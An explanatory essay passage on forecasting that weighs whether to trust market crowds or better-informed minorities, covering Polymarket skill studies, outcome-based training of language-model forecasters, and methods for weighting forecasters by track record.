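A rough calculation from the 44% figure suggests that at least four in ten of the "skilled" accounts probably have real skill. Suppose a share *f* of the accounts that passed the first test are skilled and all pass again, along with 5% of the merely lucky ones. The total share passing again is then *f* + 0.05(1 − *f*), which equals 0.44 when *f* = 0.41. The skilled share is higher if some skilled accounts failed the second test by bad luck. However, the researchers chose the second set of events at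 random rather than from a later period. The result therefore shows that some accounts were consistently good between 2023 and 2025, which is slightly different from showing that a good record in 2024 identifies the people to follow in 2025.

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) did test accounts on later questions, though only in geopolitics. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, a contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents and one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Traders gave a strike a 75% chance of happening by the end of the year and, if one happened by then, about a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of it happening by 28 February. Fan and colleagues used such prices to split each account's profit into a part from betting on whether an event would happen and a part from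 betting on when.

Of 71,133 accounts with enough bets on whether events would happen, 5.0% passed a similar test at the 5% level, which is what luck would produce. Among accounts active on at least ten questions, Fan and colleagues estimated that under 2% had real skill. Skill at timing was more common, at 7% to 11% of such accounts. It also lasted better. Of the accounts that did well on timing in the earlier half of the questions, 22.5% also did well in the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts.

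The Good Judgment Project found skill at geopolitics within a year by comparing its volunteers with one another. Such skill is hard to find on Polymarket because a trader has to beat a price that other skilled people have already moved, which is much harder than beating other volunteers. A trader could be as good as a superforecaster and still make no reliable profit.

The two Polymarket studies also cover different subjects. Sports and cryptocurrency make up over half of the trading that Gomez-Cram's team examined. As Nechepurenko points out, a basketball fan who reads injury reports quickly and a person with secret military information can both count as skilled. A language model that took "skilled" to mean good judgement on every subject could end up following the basketball fan on questions about Iran.

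### Suspected insiders

The test cannot identify someone who opens an account, makes one bet using secret information and then stops trading, because one event is too few. Gomez-Cram's team therefore looked for suspected insiders separately. They flagged accounts that opened in the week before an event, traded at least $1,000 on that event and no other, profited by at least $1,000, and stopped trading once the event resolved.

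This produced 1,950 accounts with a median profit of $2,758. Shortly before US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on 3 January 2026, three of these accounts had bet that he would be out of power by the end of the month. The skill test had classified all three as lucky winners. In April, the US Justice Department charged a soldier who had helped plan the operation with using classified information to make about $409,881 on Polymarket, nearly the same amount as one of the three accounts had made ($409,882).

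The match suggests that the screen catches some real insiders, but nobody has checked how many of the other accounts belong to newcomers who made one good bet during a big news story. The study found that the flagged accounts' trades predicted outcomes, but this is partly circular. An account that bet on a single event could hardly make $1,000 without backing the right side, so the researchers in effect selected accounts for having predicted correctly.

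Insiders also give a language model less to learn from than superforecasters do. Superforecasters can publish their forecasts and explain them, but insiders have every reason to publish nothing, so the only public trace of what they know is their effect on the price. Even that effect was hard to detect, since heavier trading by flagged accounts did not significantly reduce pricing errors.

### Can traders profit without predicting better?

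Joshua Della Vedova concludes instead that traders profit from execution, meaning the price and timing of their trades, and not from better prediction. In his study of 222 million trades, which Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* quotes, ordinary traders backed the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders backed it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

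A trader can pick fewer winners than another and still earn more, because a share that costs *c* and pays $1 with probability *h* earns *h* − *c* on average. Someone who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes five cents a share, while someone who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses five cents. Ordinary traders typically bought about three days before a contract resolved, when the price already reflected much of the news. Automated traders bought more than eight days before, and this earlier timing explains about 70% of their advantage.

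Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they count. How often a trader picks winners is a poor measure of information, since anyone can do it most of the time by buying 90-cent favourites. Some of what Della Vedova calls execution may well be information. A trader who regularly buys at 50 cents before the price climbs to 85 has probably noticed something that other people have missed.

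The skill test of Gomez-Cram's team has the opposite weakness, because it counts some good execution as skill. A program that knows nothing about an election could make two cents each time it buys at 49 cents and sells at 51. If the directions of its trades were reversed, it would sell at 49 and buy at 51, losing two cents. After enough events, the program would easily pass the test. The researchers put the most obvious market makers in a separate category, but other accounts that earn money this way could remain among the skilled 3%.

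In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) also find that successful Polymarket traders tend to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. They think insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners' results, and warn that the modest persistence they observe may reflect which accounts stay active rather than skill. *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an article by three of them in Investments & Wealth Review, adds that the top traders react fastest to new information. Reacting fast is good execution, but it also makes the price more accurate sooner.

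Both findings can therefore hold in a moderate form. Della Vedova reports that no type of trader picked winners more often than prices implied, but this is an average over large groups, and a few well-informed people would barely change it. It cannot be true both that execution explains all the profits and that every account in the skilled 3% forecasts better than the market, and some of those accounts are probably just better at trading.

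Even a trader who profits from real information can have a less accurate forecast than the market price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the price is 50 cents, the true probability is 60%, and a forecaster believes it is 90%. The forecaster buys, expecting to gain 40 cents a share, and gains 10 cents on average. But compared with forecasting the true probability, copying the forecaster's 90% would add 0.09 to the expected Brier score, while copying the price would add 0.01. A profitable trader's purchases show which way the price should move, but not how far. A language model that learned of such a purchase would do better to raise its forecast somewhat than to adopt the trader's number.

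### Does the price already contain what the minority knows?

Defenders of the crowd can reasonably reply that if a few informed traders set the price, anyone who follows the price already follows them. *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money" as well as "smart money"* (2024) points out that ordinary traders can do almost as well as the experts by relying on public odds.

Both theory and some direct evidence suggest that market prices already reflect what better-informed traders know. Siemroth argues that traders with more money have more reason to inform themselves and also move the price more, so a few of them can push it in the right direction. Fan and colleagues tried to predict whether a geopolitical event would happen within three days, first from current prices alone and then from prices together with the recent purchases of several groups, including the largest accounts and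 those with a record of good timing. With prices alone, the method ranked a day shortly before an event above a day that was not 93.5% of the time. Adding the purchases lowered this to 92.3%, so knowing what the skilled accounts had bought did not improve the predictions.

The make-up of the crowd may not matter much. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) examines whether traders' politics distorted a political price on Kalshi. Among people with more than 100 trades, the direction of trading, weighted by dollars, did not differ significantly by party, sex or age. But Kalshi's price closely followed prices on Polymarket, on the Betfair exchange and at bookmakers, so the data cannot show where it came from.

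Informed traders may move a market price only part of the way to their own estimate. In the model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. Suppose people who hold 10% of the money know that an event has an 80% chance, and everyone else thinks 50%. The price is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53, only a tenth of the way from 50% to 80%. A forecaster who follows the price has an expected Brier score 0.073 worse than one who follows the minority. Even if the minority held 90% of the money, the price would reach only 0.77. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, since it assumes that the other traders learn nothing from the price rise.

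Real market prices do seem to be less extreme than the traders' combined knowledge would justify. According to Hanson, extremizing the prices in the intelligence tournament made them more accurate, which it could not have done if they had already reflected everything the traders knew. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds the same overpricing of long shots on Polymarket that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi.

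*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* also compares the tournament's market prices with its polls. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of polled forecasts. But team polls became more accurate than the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records and recalibrated the result. The polls' lead was greatest at the start of long questions. Because the researchers made all three changes, their result does not show how much the weighting by record contributed. The success of elite crowds also does not show that an open market would improve by excluding everyone else, because the elite already trade in it.

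Removing everyone but the better-informed minority from a market could even backfire, because informed traders profit from the losses of uninformed ones. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* explains that uninformed traders push prices away from the truth, but that without them, being informed is less profitable, so fewer people collect information.

How much of a better-informed minority's knowledge a crowd forecast reflects depends on whether the forecast is a market price or a median. In a busy market where informed people can bet large sums, the price probably reflects most of the information they are willing to trade on, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to depart from it. The price may reflect much less in a small market or one with low betting limits. A median gives the minority no extra influence. If five of a hundred forecasters learn that a strike has been called off and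 cut their forecasts of it from 60% to 2%, the median will hardly move, and a language model that follows it will miss almost everything those five people know.

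## The case for learning from outcomes how much to trust each

The third view is that a forecaster should weight the crowd and the informed minority by their records on resolved questions, rather than commit to either in advance. If market prices have been accurate on elections but poor on labour disputes, a model should rely on them for elections and use other sources for labour disputes. If a group of experts has usually been right when it disagreed with the market, its opinion should count for more. The crowd can still get all the weight if its record justifies it.

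Developers can use outcomes in two ways. Outcome training adjusts the model according to how past questions resolved, so that it learns which evidence to believe. Developers can also leave each forecaster unchanged and use its past errors to set its weight in an average.

### What a model learns from each kind of label

A label is the answer that a training example gives as correct. For a forecasting question, the label can be the outcome (1 or 0) or the crowd's forecast, such as 0.6. Suppose training penalises the squared gap between the model's forecast *p* and the label *z*. Over all the questions on which the model sees the same evidence *x*, the average penalty is

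E[(*p* − *z*)² | *x*] = (*p* − E[*z* | *x*])² + Var(*z* | *x*),

where E[*z* | *x*] is the average label on those questions and Var(*z* | *x*) is the labels' variance. The forecast affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *p* equals the average label.

A model trained on outcomes converges on the probability of an event given all the evidence it has, because the average of the outcomes is the share of events that happen. This requires the model to be flexible enough and to have enough questions to learn from. If it is trained on crowd forecasts instead, it converges on the forecast the crowd would be expected to make.

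In some lawsuits, the newspapers favour the plaintiff but the court filings reveal a serious weakness in the case. A crowd that reads only the newspapers might put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 60%, when plaintiffs with that weakness win only 30% of the time. A model that reads the filings and trains on outcomes would learn to forecast 30%. If it trained on the crowd's forecasts instead, it would learn to ignore the filings and forecast 60%, because the people it imitates never read them.

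Training on outcomes and training on the crowd's forecasts lead to the same forecast if the crowd is calibrated and has used all the evidence the model has. The crowd may know other things too, but over many questions that extra knowledge raises its forecast about as much as it lowers it. So the case for outcome labels depends on the crowd being biased or missing some of the model's evidence.

### The noise in outcomes

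Crowd forecasts have a big advantage over outcomes as labels because they are much less noisy. An event with a probability of 0.7 produces a label of 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Crowd forecasts of similar events might vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1, a variance of only 0.01.

Suppose a model estimates a probability by averaging the labels of *n* similar questions. Its expected squared error is 0.21/*n* if the labels are outcomes and *b*² + 0.01/*n* if they are crowd forecasts, where *b* is the crowd's bias. If the crowd is unbiased, the model needs 21 times as many outcomes as crowd forecasts to be as accurate, but if the crowd is biased, outcomes are better labels once *n* exceeds 0.20/*b*².

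| Crowd's bias | Similar questions needed before outcomes are better labels |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 20 |

Eighty similar questions may be easy to find for central bank decisions but impossible for strikes by Nigerian lecturers. A language model can carry some lessons from one kind of dispute to another, such as discounting a negotiator's threats, so it doesn't have to learn about each kind from scratch. But it cannot learn from outcomes that are years away. The question about Cavendish bananas in 2035 won't have an outcome to learn from for years, whereas a crowd forecast for it is available today.

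Good questions are also scarcer than the size of prediction markets suggests. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, counted about 848,000 numerical questions that Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi resolved in 2026. After it removed duplicates, sports, weather, cryptocurrency prices and trivia such as video views, about 3,900 remained. Mantic had language models write 45,000 more from news reports, according to Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026). (Thinking Machines is the AI company whose training service Mantic used.)

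Mantic also illustrated the noise with a simulation of 250 trials. An overconfident forecast outscored a calibrated one in 60% of them, but it lost so heavily in the rest that the calibrated forecast did much better on average. To make training steadier, Mantic mixes two scores. One depends on the outcome, and the other is the forecast's expected score if a reference forecast, made by several leading models together, were exactly right.

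This compromise brings back some of the bias. When the reward puts weight λ on the outcome score and 1 − λ on a reference forecast *r*, the model maximizes its expected reward on a yes/no event with probability *q* by answering λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*. With equal weights, a reference that is 0.10 too high makes the model's best answer 0.05 too high. That bias may be worth accepting if there are few questions and the reference is accurate.

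### How outcome training works

Most forecasters trained on outcomes use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose a model answers a question four times, writing out its reasoning each time, and gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, with an average of 0.235. Training strengthens the reasoning that led to 0.6 and 0.8, which did better than average, and weakens the reasoning that led to 0.3 and 0.5.

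The attempt that produced the 0.8 forecast may just have been lucky. If such events happen only 30% of the time, the reasoning behind 0.3 will do best on most other similar questions. One outcome is weak evidence of which reasoning to trust, but the errors largely cancel over thousands of questions.

They cancel only if training preserves the size of each gain and loss. A common version of the method doesn't, because it divides the differences between attempts' scores by their standard deviation. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and two attempts answer 0.9 and 1. The answer of 1 scores better by 0.01 when the event happens and worse by 0.19 when it doesn't, so 0.9 is the better answer on average. After the division, the two differences count equally. Because the answer of 1 scores better nine times out of ten, training pushes the model towards certainty.

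Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 8% without it. The model gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event.

They got better results with methods that leave out the division. Their model has 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. They trained it on about 100,000 questions in date order, along with news headlines from before each forecast. Software wrote most of the questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained *Foresight-32B*, a model about twice that size, on only 5,120 questions about news events, most of which resolved within days or weeks.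 *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe published by Thinking Machines, used 1,024 market questions and left the market prices out of the prompts.

| Model | Test questions | Brier score before training | Brier score after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 (seven runs combined) | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market price: 0.151 |
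| Foresight-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | A model seven times larger: 0.211 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 256 market questions | 0.200 | 0.171 | Always giving the training base rate: 0.229 |
| GLM-5.3 | The same 256 | 0.205 | 0.153 | As above |

The sets of test questions differ in difficulty, so only comparisons within a row (or between the last two rows) mean much. All four models improved. Averaging doesn't explain Foresight-32B's improvement, since taking the median of seven runs of the untrained model lowered its score only to 0.239. But the untrained model was barely better than answering 50% every time, so it had plenty of room to improve.

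The market price was still far more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter model, but the model's simulated bets made money. Almost all of the profit came from bets made when the price was between 40 and 60 cents. These bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than prices implied. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance. Learning from outcomes had not made the model good enough to replace the crowd, but its forecasts reflected some information that the price left out.

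### Getting more from each outcome

Part of the noise comes from yes/no questions, because a model can reason badly and still pick the right side half the time. A model that correctly answers a question with many possible answers probably reasoned well. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore trained their model, OpenForecaster, mostly on questions of this kind, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister.

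OpenForecaster gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. Its Brier-style score is 2*q* − *q*² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *t*, the expected score is 2*tq* − *q*², which is highest at *q* = *t*, where it equals *t*². On a hard question with *t* = 0.1, a best guess given with *q* = 0.1 scores only 0.01 on average. Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores 0, which is nearly as good, and a model trained on this score alone did so about 40% of the time.

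Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a point for a correct answer. The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still does best by stating its honest probability. But the expected reward for the hard guess rises from 0.01 to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

They made about 52,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. Most of the work was discarding bad ones. Over 40% of the questions chosen at an intermediate stage contained the answer, and training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse. Trained on the filtered questions, the 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions from later months and different newspapers. But training only on open-ended questions did not improve its forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, so they trained the final version on both kinds.

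A larger model can benefit too. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes/no questions. With Mantic's research and tools, the model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. On this scale, answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without the research and tools, training added only three points. Mantic's November system, which does its own research, is about as accurate on numerical questions as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, for a fifteenth of the cost.

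A forecaster needs to do its own research because deciding what to read is part of deciding whom to trust. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that a model trained on a fixed set of articles does not learn to search for information. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained the search as well, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. The resulting small model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. On the usual Brier scale, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so this result is better evidence that the small model saves money than that it forecasts well. Its lead was widest on questions where the crowd was undecided.

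Most of these tests used events that were already over, so there is some risk that the models had seen the results. A live ranking such as ForecastBench avoids that problem. Lightning Rod (2026), the company that developed Foresight-32B, reports that its later model Foresight-v3 reached fourth place on ForecastBench in July 2026, with 67.7 points compared with 69.3 for the superforecaster median.

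A model can forecast better after training without having learned whom to trust. It could hedge less, or learn how often events of a certain kind happen. In the Thinking Machines recipe, GLM-5.3 also picked the right side of 50% more often after training, 78.3% of the time instead of 72.5%. Hedging less only moves forecasts further from 50%, so it can't explain that gain, but a better sense of base rates could. To show that training on outcomes changes how much a model trusts each source, an experiment would have to vary the source of a claim, keep the other evidence the same, and compare how far the forecast moves with the source before and after training.

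### Metaculus's test of matching the crowd

A Metaculus experiment shows what can go wrong when developers use the crowd's forecast as the right answer. Wilson wanted to find better prompts for forecasting models without waiting for questions to resolve. The method was to score each forecast *p* as if the community forecast *c* were the true probability:

100 × [*c*(1 + log₂ *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 + log₂(1 − *p*))].

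This score is highest when *p* = *c*, so a model loses points for disagreeing with the community even when it is right. Suppose the community's forecast is 0.6 and a model has found good evidence that the true probability is 0.9. Answering 0.9 scores −42, while repeating 0.6 scores 3. If Wilson waited for outcomes instead, 0.9 would score 53 on average and 0.6 would score 20.

Wilson acknowledged this flaw but accepted it in return for faster and less noisy scores. A program wrote 25 prompts, tried them on 112 open questions, altered and combined the best five, and repeated this until it had tried 100 prompts. On 230 other open questions, the best prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 21.5, compared with 15.0 for Metaculus's standard prompt. A forecaster that copied the community exactly would have scored 38.8.

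Metaculus then entered both prompts in its autumn 2025 tournament, which scored them on outcomes. Over about 350 questions, the tuned prompt earned 2.76 points per question and the standard one earned 4.71. Tuning the prompt had brought GPT-4.1 closer to the crowd but had apparently made it a worse forecaster.

The crowd's bias is only one possible reason. Some community forecasts may have been out of date when Wilson used them, and the tuning questions may have differed from those in the tournament. The tuning was also based on single answers, whereas Metaculus normally combines five. Two points per question could also be partly luck. The experiment changed only the wording of a prompt, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer trained a model on a million crowd forecasts.

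Imitating the crowd probably helps most when a model is much less accurate than the crowd, because almost any move towards the crowd's forecast is then an improvement. Models now match the crowd's accuracy or come close, so a large part of what they could still learn by imitating it is the crowd's mistakes.

### How much weight each forecast should get

Developers who don't want to retrain a model can still use outcomes to combine forecasts. Take two forecasts with no systematic bias, whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the second forecast gets weight *w* and the first gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

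(1 − *w*)²σ₁² + *w*²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight for the second forecast:

*w* = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published this formula in 1969. If the first forecast's typical error is 1 and the second's is 1.2, the formula gives the weaker forecast a weight of 0.41 when their errors are uncorrelated and about 0.32 when the correlation is 0.5. The weight falls to zero at a correlation of about 0.83. Above that it is negative, which moves the combined forecast away from the weaker one. Small mistakes in estimating the correlation make negative weights risky to use.

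The crowd can therefore be useful even when an informed minority is more accurate. A slightly less accurate forecast is worth including if it is wrong on different questions. Likewise, a very accurate model adds little to a market whose traders have all read the same pages as the model. Researchers have to measure how much weight current models should get alongside a market price.

Correlations between models' errors are easy to misread when forecasts are scored against yes/no outcomes. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models about 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search. The models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.62 on events after the study's training cutoff, up from 0.42 on earlier events. Some of that correlation would exist even if the models had nothing in common, because an unlikely outcome gives every sensible forecast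 a large error.

Suppose two forecasts typically miss the true probability by 0.10 and 0.12, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the events happen about 70% of the time. The best weight for the second forecast is 0.32, even though the errors have a correlation of about 0.97 when measured against the outcomes. The randomness of the outcomes adds the same 0.21 to both variances and to the covariance, so it cancels out of the formula for the weight.

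That randomness still makes the weight hard to estimate. In this example the mean squared gap between the two forecasts is 0.0124, and a weight that is off by *d* adds 0.0124*d*² to the expected Brier score. Using equal weights instead of the best ones adds about 0.0004. Estimating the weight from *n* resolved questions adds about 0.22/*n* on average, so the learned weight does better than a plain average only after about 560 questions. This may be why the plain average so often does well against cleverer methods.

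Trusting all forecasters equally is less safe when some of them are bad. In the summer 2026 Metaculus tournament, Wilson found that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professional forecasters, a gap that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind. Removing forecasters with poor records takes much less data than estimating an exact weight for each good one.

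Mantic's results show that a model can add more to a combined forecast when its errors differ from those of the other models. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found had two from the GPT-OSS-120B it had trained on outcomes and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made such similar forecasts that combining the two gained little. The trained model was about as accurate as they were, but its forecasts were less like theirs, and only Grok 4 was harder to replace. Mantic appears to have chosen the combination using the test questions themselves, so the best shares might be different on new questions.

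### What a forecaster should report

Lewis advises forecasters to share an independent view, based on their own reading of the evidence, but to act on an all-things-considered one. The weights above show how much accuracy can drop when a model shares its all-things-considered view instead.

Suppose the crowd's forecast is 0.60, a model's own reading of the evidence points to 0.90, and the model's reading should get a weight of 0.32. The best combined forecast is 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.30, or about 0.70. If a person consults only the model, it should answer 0.70. But if the model reports 0.70 to a website that then combines it with the crowd's forecast using the same weight, the result is about 0.63. The crowd's forecast has been counted twice, which reduces the weight on the model's own evidence from 32% to about 10%.

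A website that learned its weights from outcomes would eventually give nearly all the weight to the model's 0.70, an adjustment that a website using a plain average or a median can't make. A forecaster should therefore report its independent view if its number will be averaged with others, and its all-things-considered view if people consult it alone.

Training affects whether a model learns to give an independent view or an all-things-considered forecast. If the prompt includes a market price and the reward is the model's own Brier score, the best strategy is to use the price, so the model learns to give an all-things-considered forecast. Rewarding it for the accuracy of the average of its forecast and the crowd's wouldn't produce an independent view either. If the two have equal weight and the crowd is at 0.6, a model whose own estimate is 0.7 does best by reporting 0.8, which makes the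 average 0.7.

A simpler way to get an independent view is to leave the price out of the prompt, block pages that quote it, and score the model on outcomes. The view is only partly independent, because the model has already absorbed much popular opinion from its training text, but this method keeps today's price from counting twice.

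## Can the better-informed minority be picked out before the outcome is known?

It is easy to tell who was well informed after a question has resolved, but anyone who wants to follow a better-informed minority has to identify it beforehand. If nobody can do that, following the crowd is safer, even when a few people know better. The three views first disagree about whether it can be done.

### What an outsider can go by

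Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their credentials, signs of bias, their track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

Novices usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. A well-coached speaker can give the same impression, however. A language model is less of a novice than Goldman's typical juror because it can follow a technical argument, but it still has to take most of the facts on trust.

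Counting supporters can mislead badly. Suppose that two people, X and Y, both say that a strike will happen. Their agreement multiplies the odds of a strike by

[P(X says so | strike) / P(X says so | no strike)] × [P(Y says so | X does, strike) / P(Y says so | X does, no strike)].

If X is three times as likely to predict a strike when one is coming as when one isn't, X's prediction triples the odds of a strike. If Y is equally reliable, investigated separately and also predicts a strike, the two predictions together multiply the odds by nine. But if Y just repeats X, Y's prediction doesn't change the odds any further. Goldman points out that this holds even if Y repeats X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right than when X is wrong. So fifty news sites that quote the same union official are little better evidence than one.

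Bias is often easier to spot than error. Goldman cites work by Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999) on published studies of new cancer drugs. Of those that nonprofit organisations funded, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies funded. (Companies may also choose more promising drugs to study, so bias need not explain the whole gap.)

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be checkable by anyone later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everyone there will be able to see on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands how they do it. This test suits forecasting unusually well because the answers to forecasting questions eventually become known. *No Trespassing!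 Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues more pessimistically that philosophers should give up on Goldman's problem of how novices can tell which experts to trust.

### When should a dissenter expect to be right?

Lewis asks people who reject a consensus, "How are you better?" Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, would first ask whether anyone could gain by correcting the consensus if it were wrong. If a heavily traded share were mispriced, traders could gain by correcting the price and would do so, so Yudkowsky defers to the price completely.

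The Bank of Japan is Yudkowsky's example of the opposite case. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could change its policy. Yudkowsky sided with economics bloggers who said the bank was creating too little money. It soon changed course, and the economy grew by 2.3%.

One reader replies that Japan had been doing better than its critics assumed. From 1992 to 2007, its output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, not far behind the United States at 2.0%. Another points out that a modest person could have reached Yudkowsky's conclusion by trusting the economists with the best records, without judging the arguments.

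In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the same book, Yudkowsky suggests that a person might substantially improve on existing knowledge by themselves between zero and two times in a lifetime. He thinks it is much easier to pick the right side in a dispute between experts, just as it is easier to guess which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race than to win it. He also warns that people who look for broken incentives will find them everywhere, and admits losing a $25 bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson.

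Weak incentives are one more reason for a language model to look for a better-informed minority where the crowd's forecast is a community median or comes from a small market, before looking in busy markets. But weak incentives show only that the crowd could be wrong, not who is right or even whether the crowd's forecast is too high or too low.

### Averaging a few people with good records

The simplest way to use track records is to follow whoever has the best one. This often fails because the top forecaster in one period was partly lucky. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey for the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, Sohn ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

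They recommend ranking people by past accuracy and taking a plain average of the top three to six. An example from their paper helps to show why. Five committee members forecast the attendance at a series of films, and their typical errors are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Of 96 adults whom the researchers asked, 67 thought that the average of all five forecasts would be off by 30. In fact, some of the errors would cancel. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical error of the average is the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by the number of people:

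√(10² + 20² + 30² + 40² + 50²) / 5 ≈ 15.

The table compares this with smaller groups, first when the ranking is correct and then when bad luck has swapped the best and fourth-best members in the ranking.

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error, correct ranking | Typical error, best and fourth-best swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 10 | 40 |
| Top two | 11 | 22 |
| Top three | 12 | 18 |
| All five | 15 | 15 |

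Following only the top-ranked person works best if the ranking is right but very badly if it is wrong. Following the top three is slightly less accurate when the ranking is right, but it avoids most of the damage when the ranking is wrong.

Mannes and colleagues tested the method on 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. Small groups were almost always more accurate than the top-ranked person, and often more accurate than much larger crowds. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* found that in fantasy soccer, where millions of people pick players each season, it was also possible to identify a smaller, more accurate crowd in advance. According to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll intends the method for cases with 30 to 100 people to choose from.

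The method needs records that predict future accuracy. Without them, people tend to judge expertise by how confident someone sounds or how much they talk, which are both poor guides. The few forecasters with the best records may also have done well for the same reason, such as trusting the same source, which has been right so far. Their errors are then correlated, so averaging three of their forecasts is hardly safer than following one.

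### Weighting people by what they add to the crowd

A good record may just mean that somebody answered easy questions. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) therefore measures how much the crowd's score improves when a person is included. Suppose three people forecast 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. The average is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. Without the third person, the average would be 0.6 and its squared error 0.16, so that person contributed 0.07. Including either of the others raised the error by about 0.03. A person's contribution is the average of these differences over all the questions they answered. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

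They tried this on 104 events from a public forecasting website, using the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. To predict each event, they calculated the weights from the other 103. On the usual Brier scale, their results were:

| How the forecasts were combined | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Weighted by past scores, all 420 people | 0.227 |
| Weighted by past scores, top 220 | 0.199 |
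| Plain average of all 420 | 0.163 |
| Plain average of the 220 who improved the crowd | 0.135 |
| Those 220, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |

Weighting people by their past scores did worse than ignoring those scores. Budescu and Chen think this is because nearly everyone scores well on some questions and badly on others, so absolute scores are a poor measure of who knows more. People on this site also chose which questions to answer, which probably contributed to the result.

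Some of the 103 other events resolved after the one being predicted, so a real forecaster couldn't have known their outcomes. A fairer test on 90 later events used weights based only on questions that had already resolved. Weighting by contribution still lowered the Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121 and beat the plain average on 71 of the 90 events. But on the 16 economic events, it worsened the score from 0.163 to 0.214.

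A high contributor can be a poor choice to follow alone. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and two people forecast 0.6. A third who honestly says 0.8 brings the average to 0.67, but one who exaggerates and says 1 brings it to 0.73, which is closer to the truth. The exaggerator therefore contributes more, even though their own forecast is worse. Budescu and Chen themselves say that past accuracy is the better measure for choosing a single expert.

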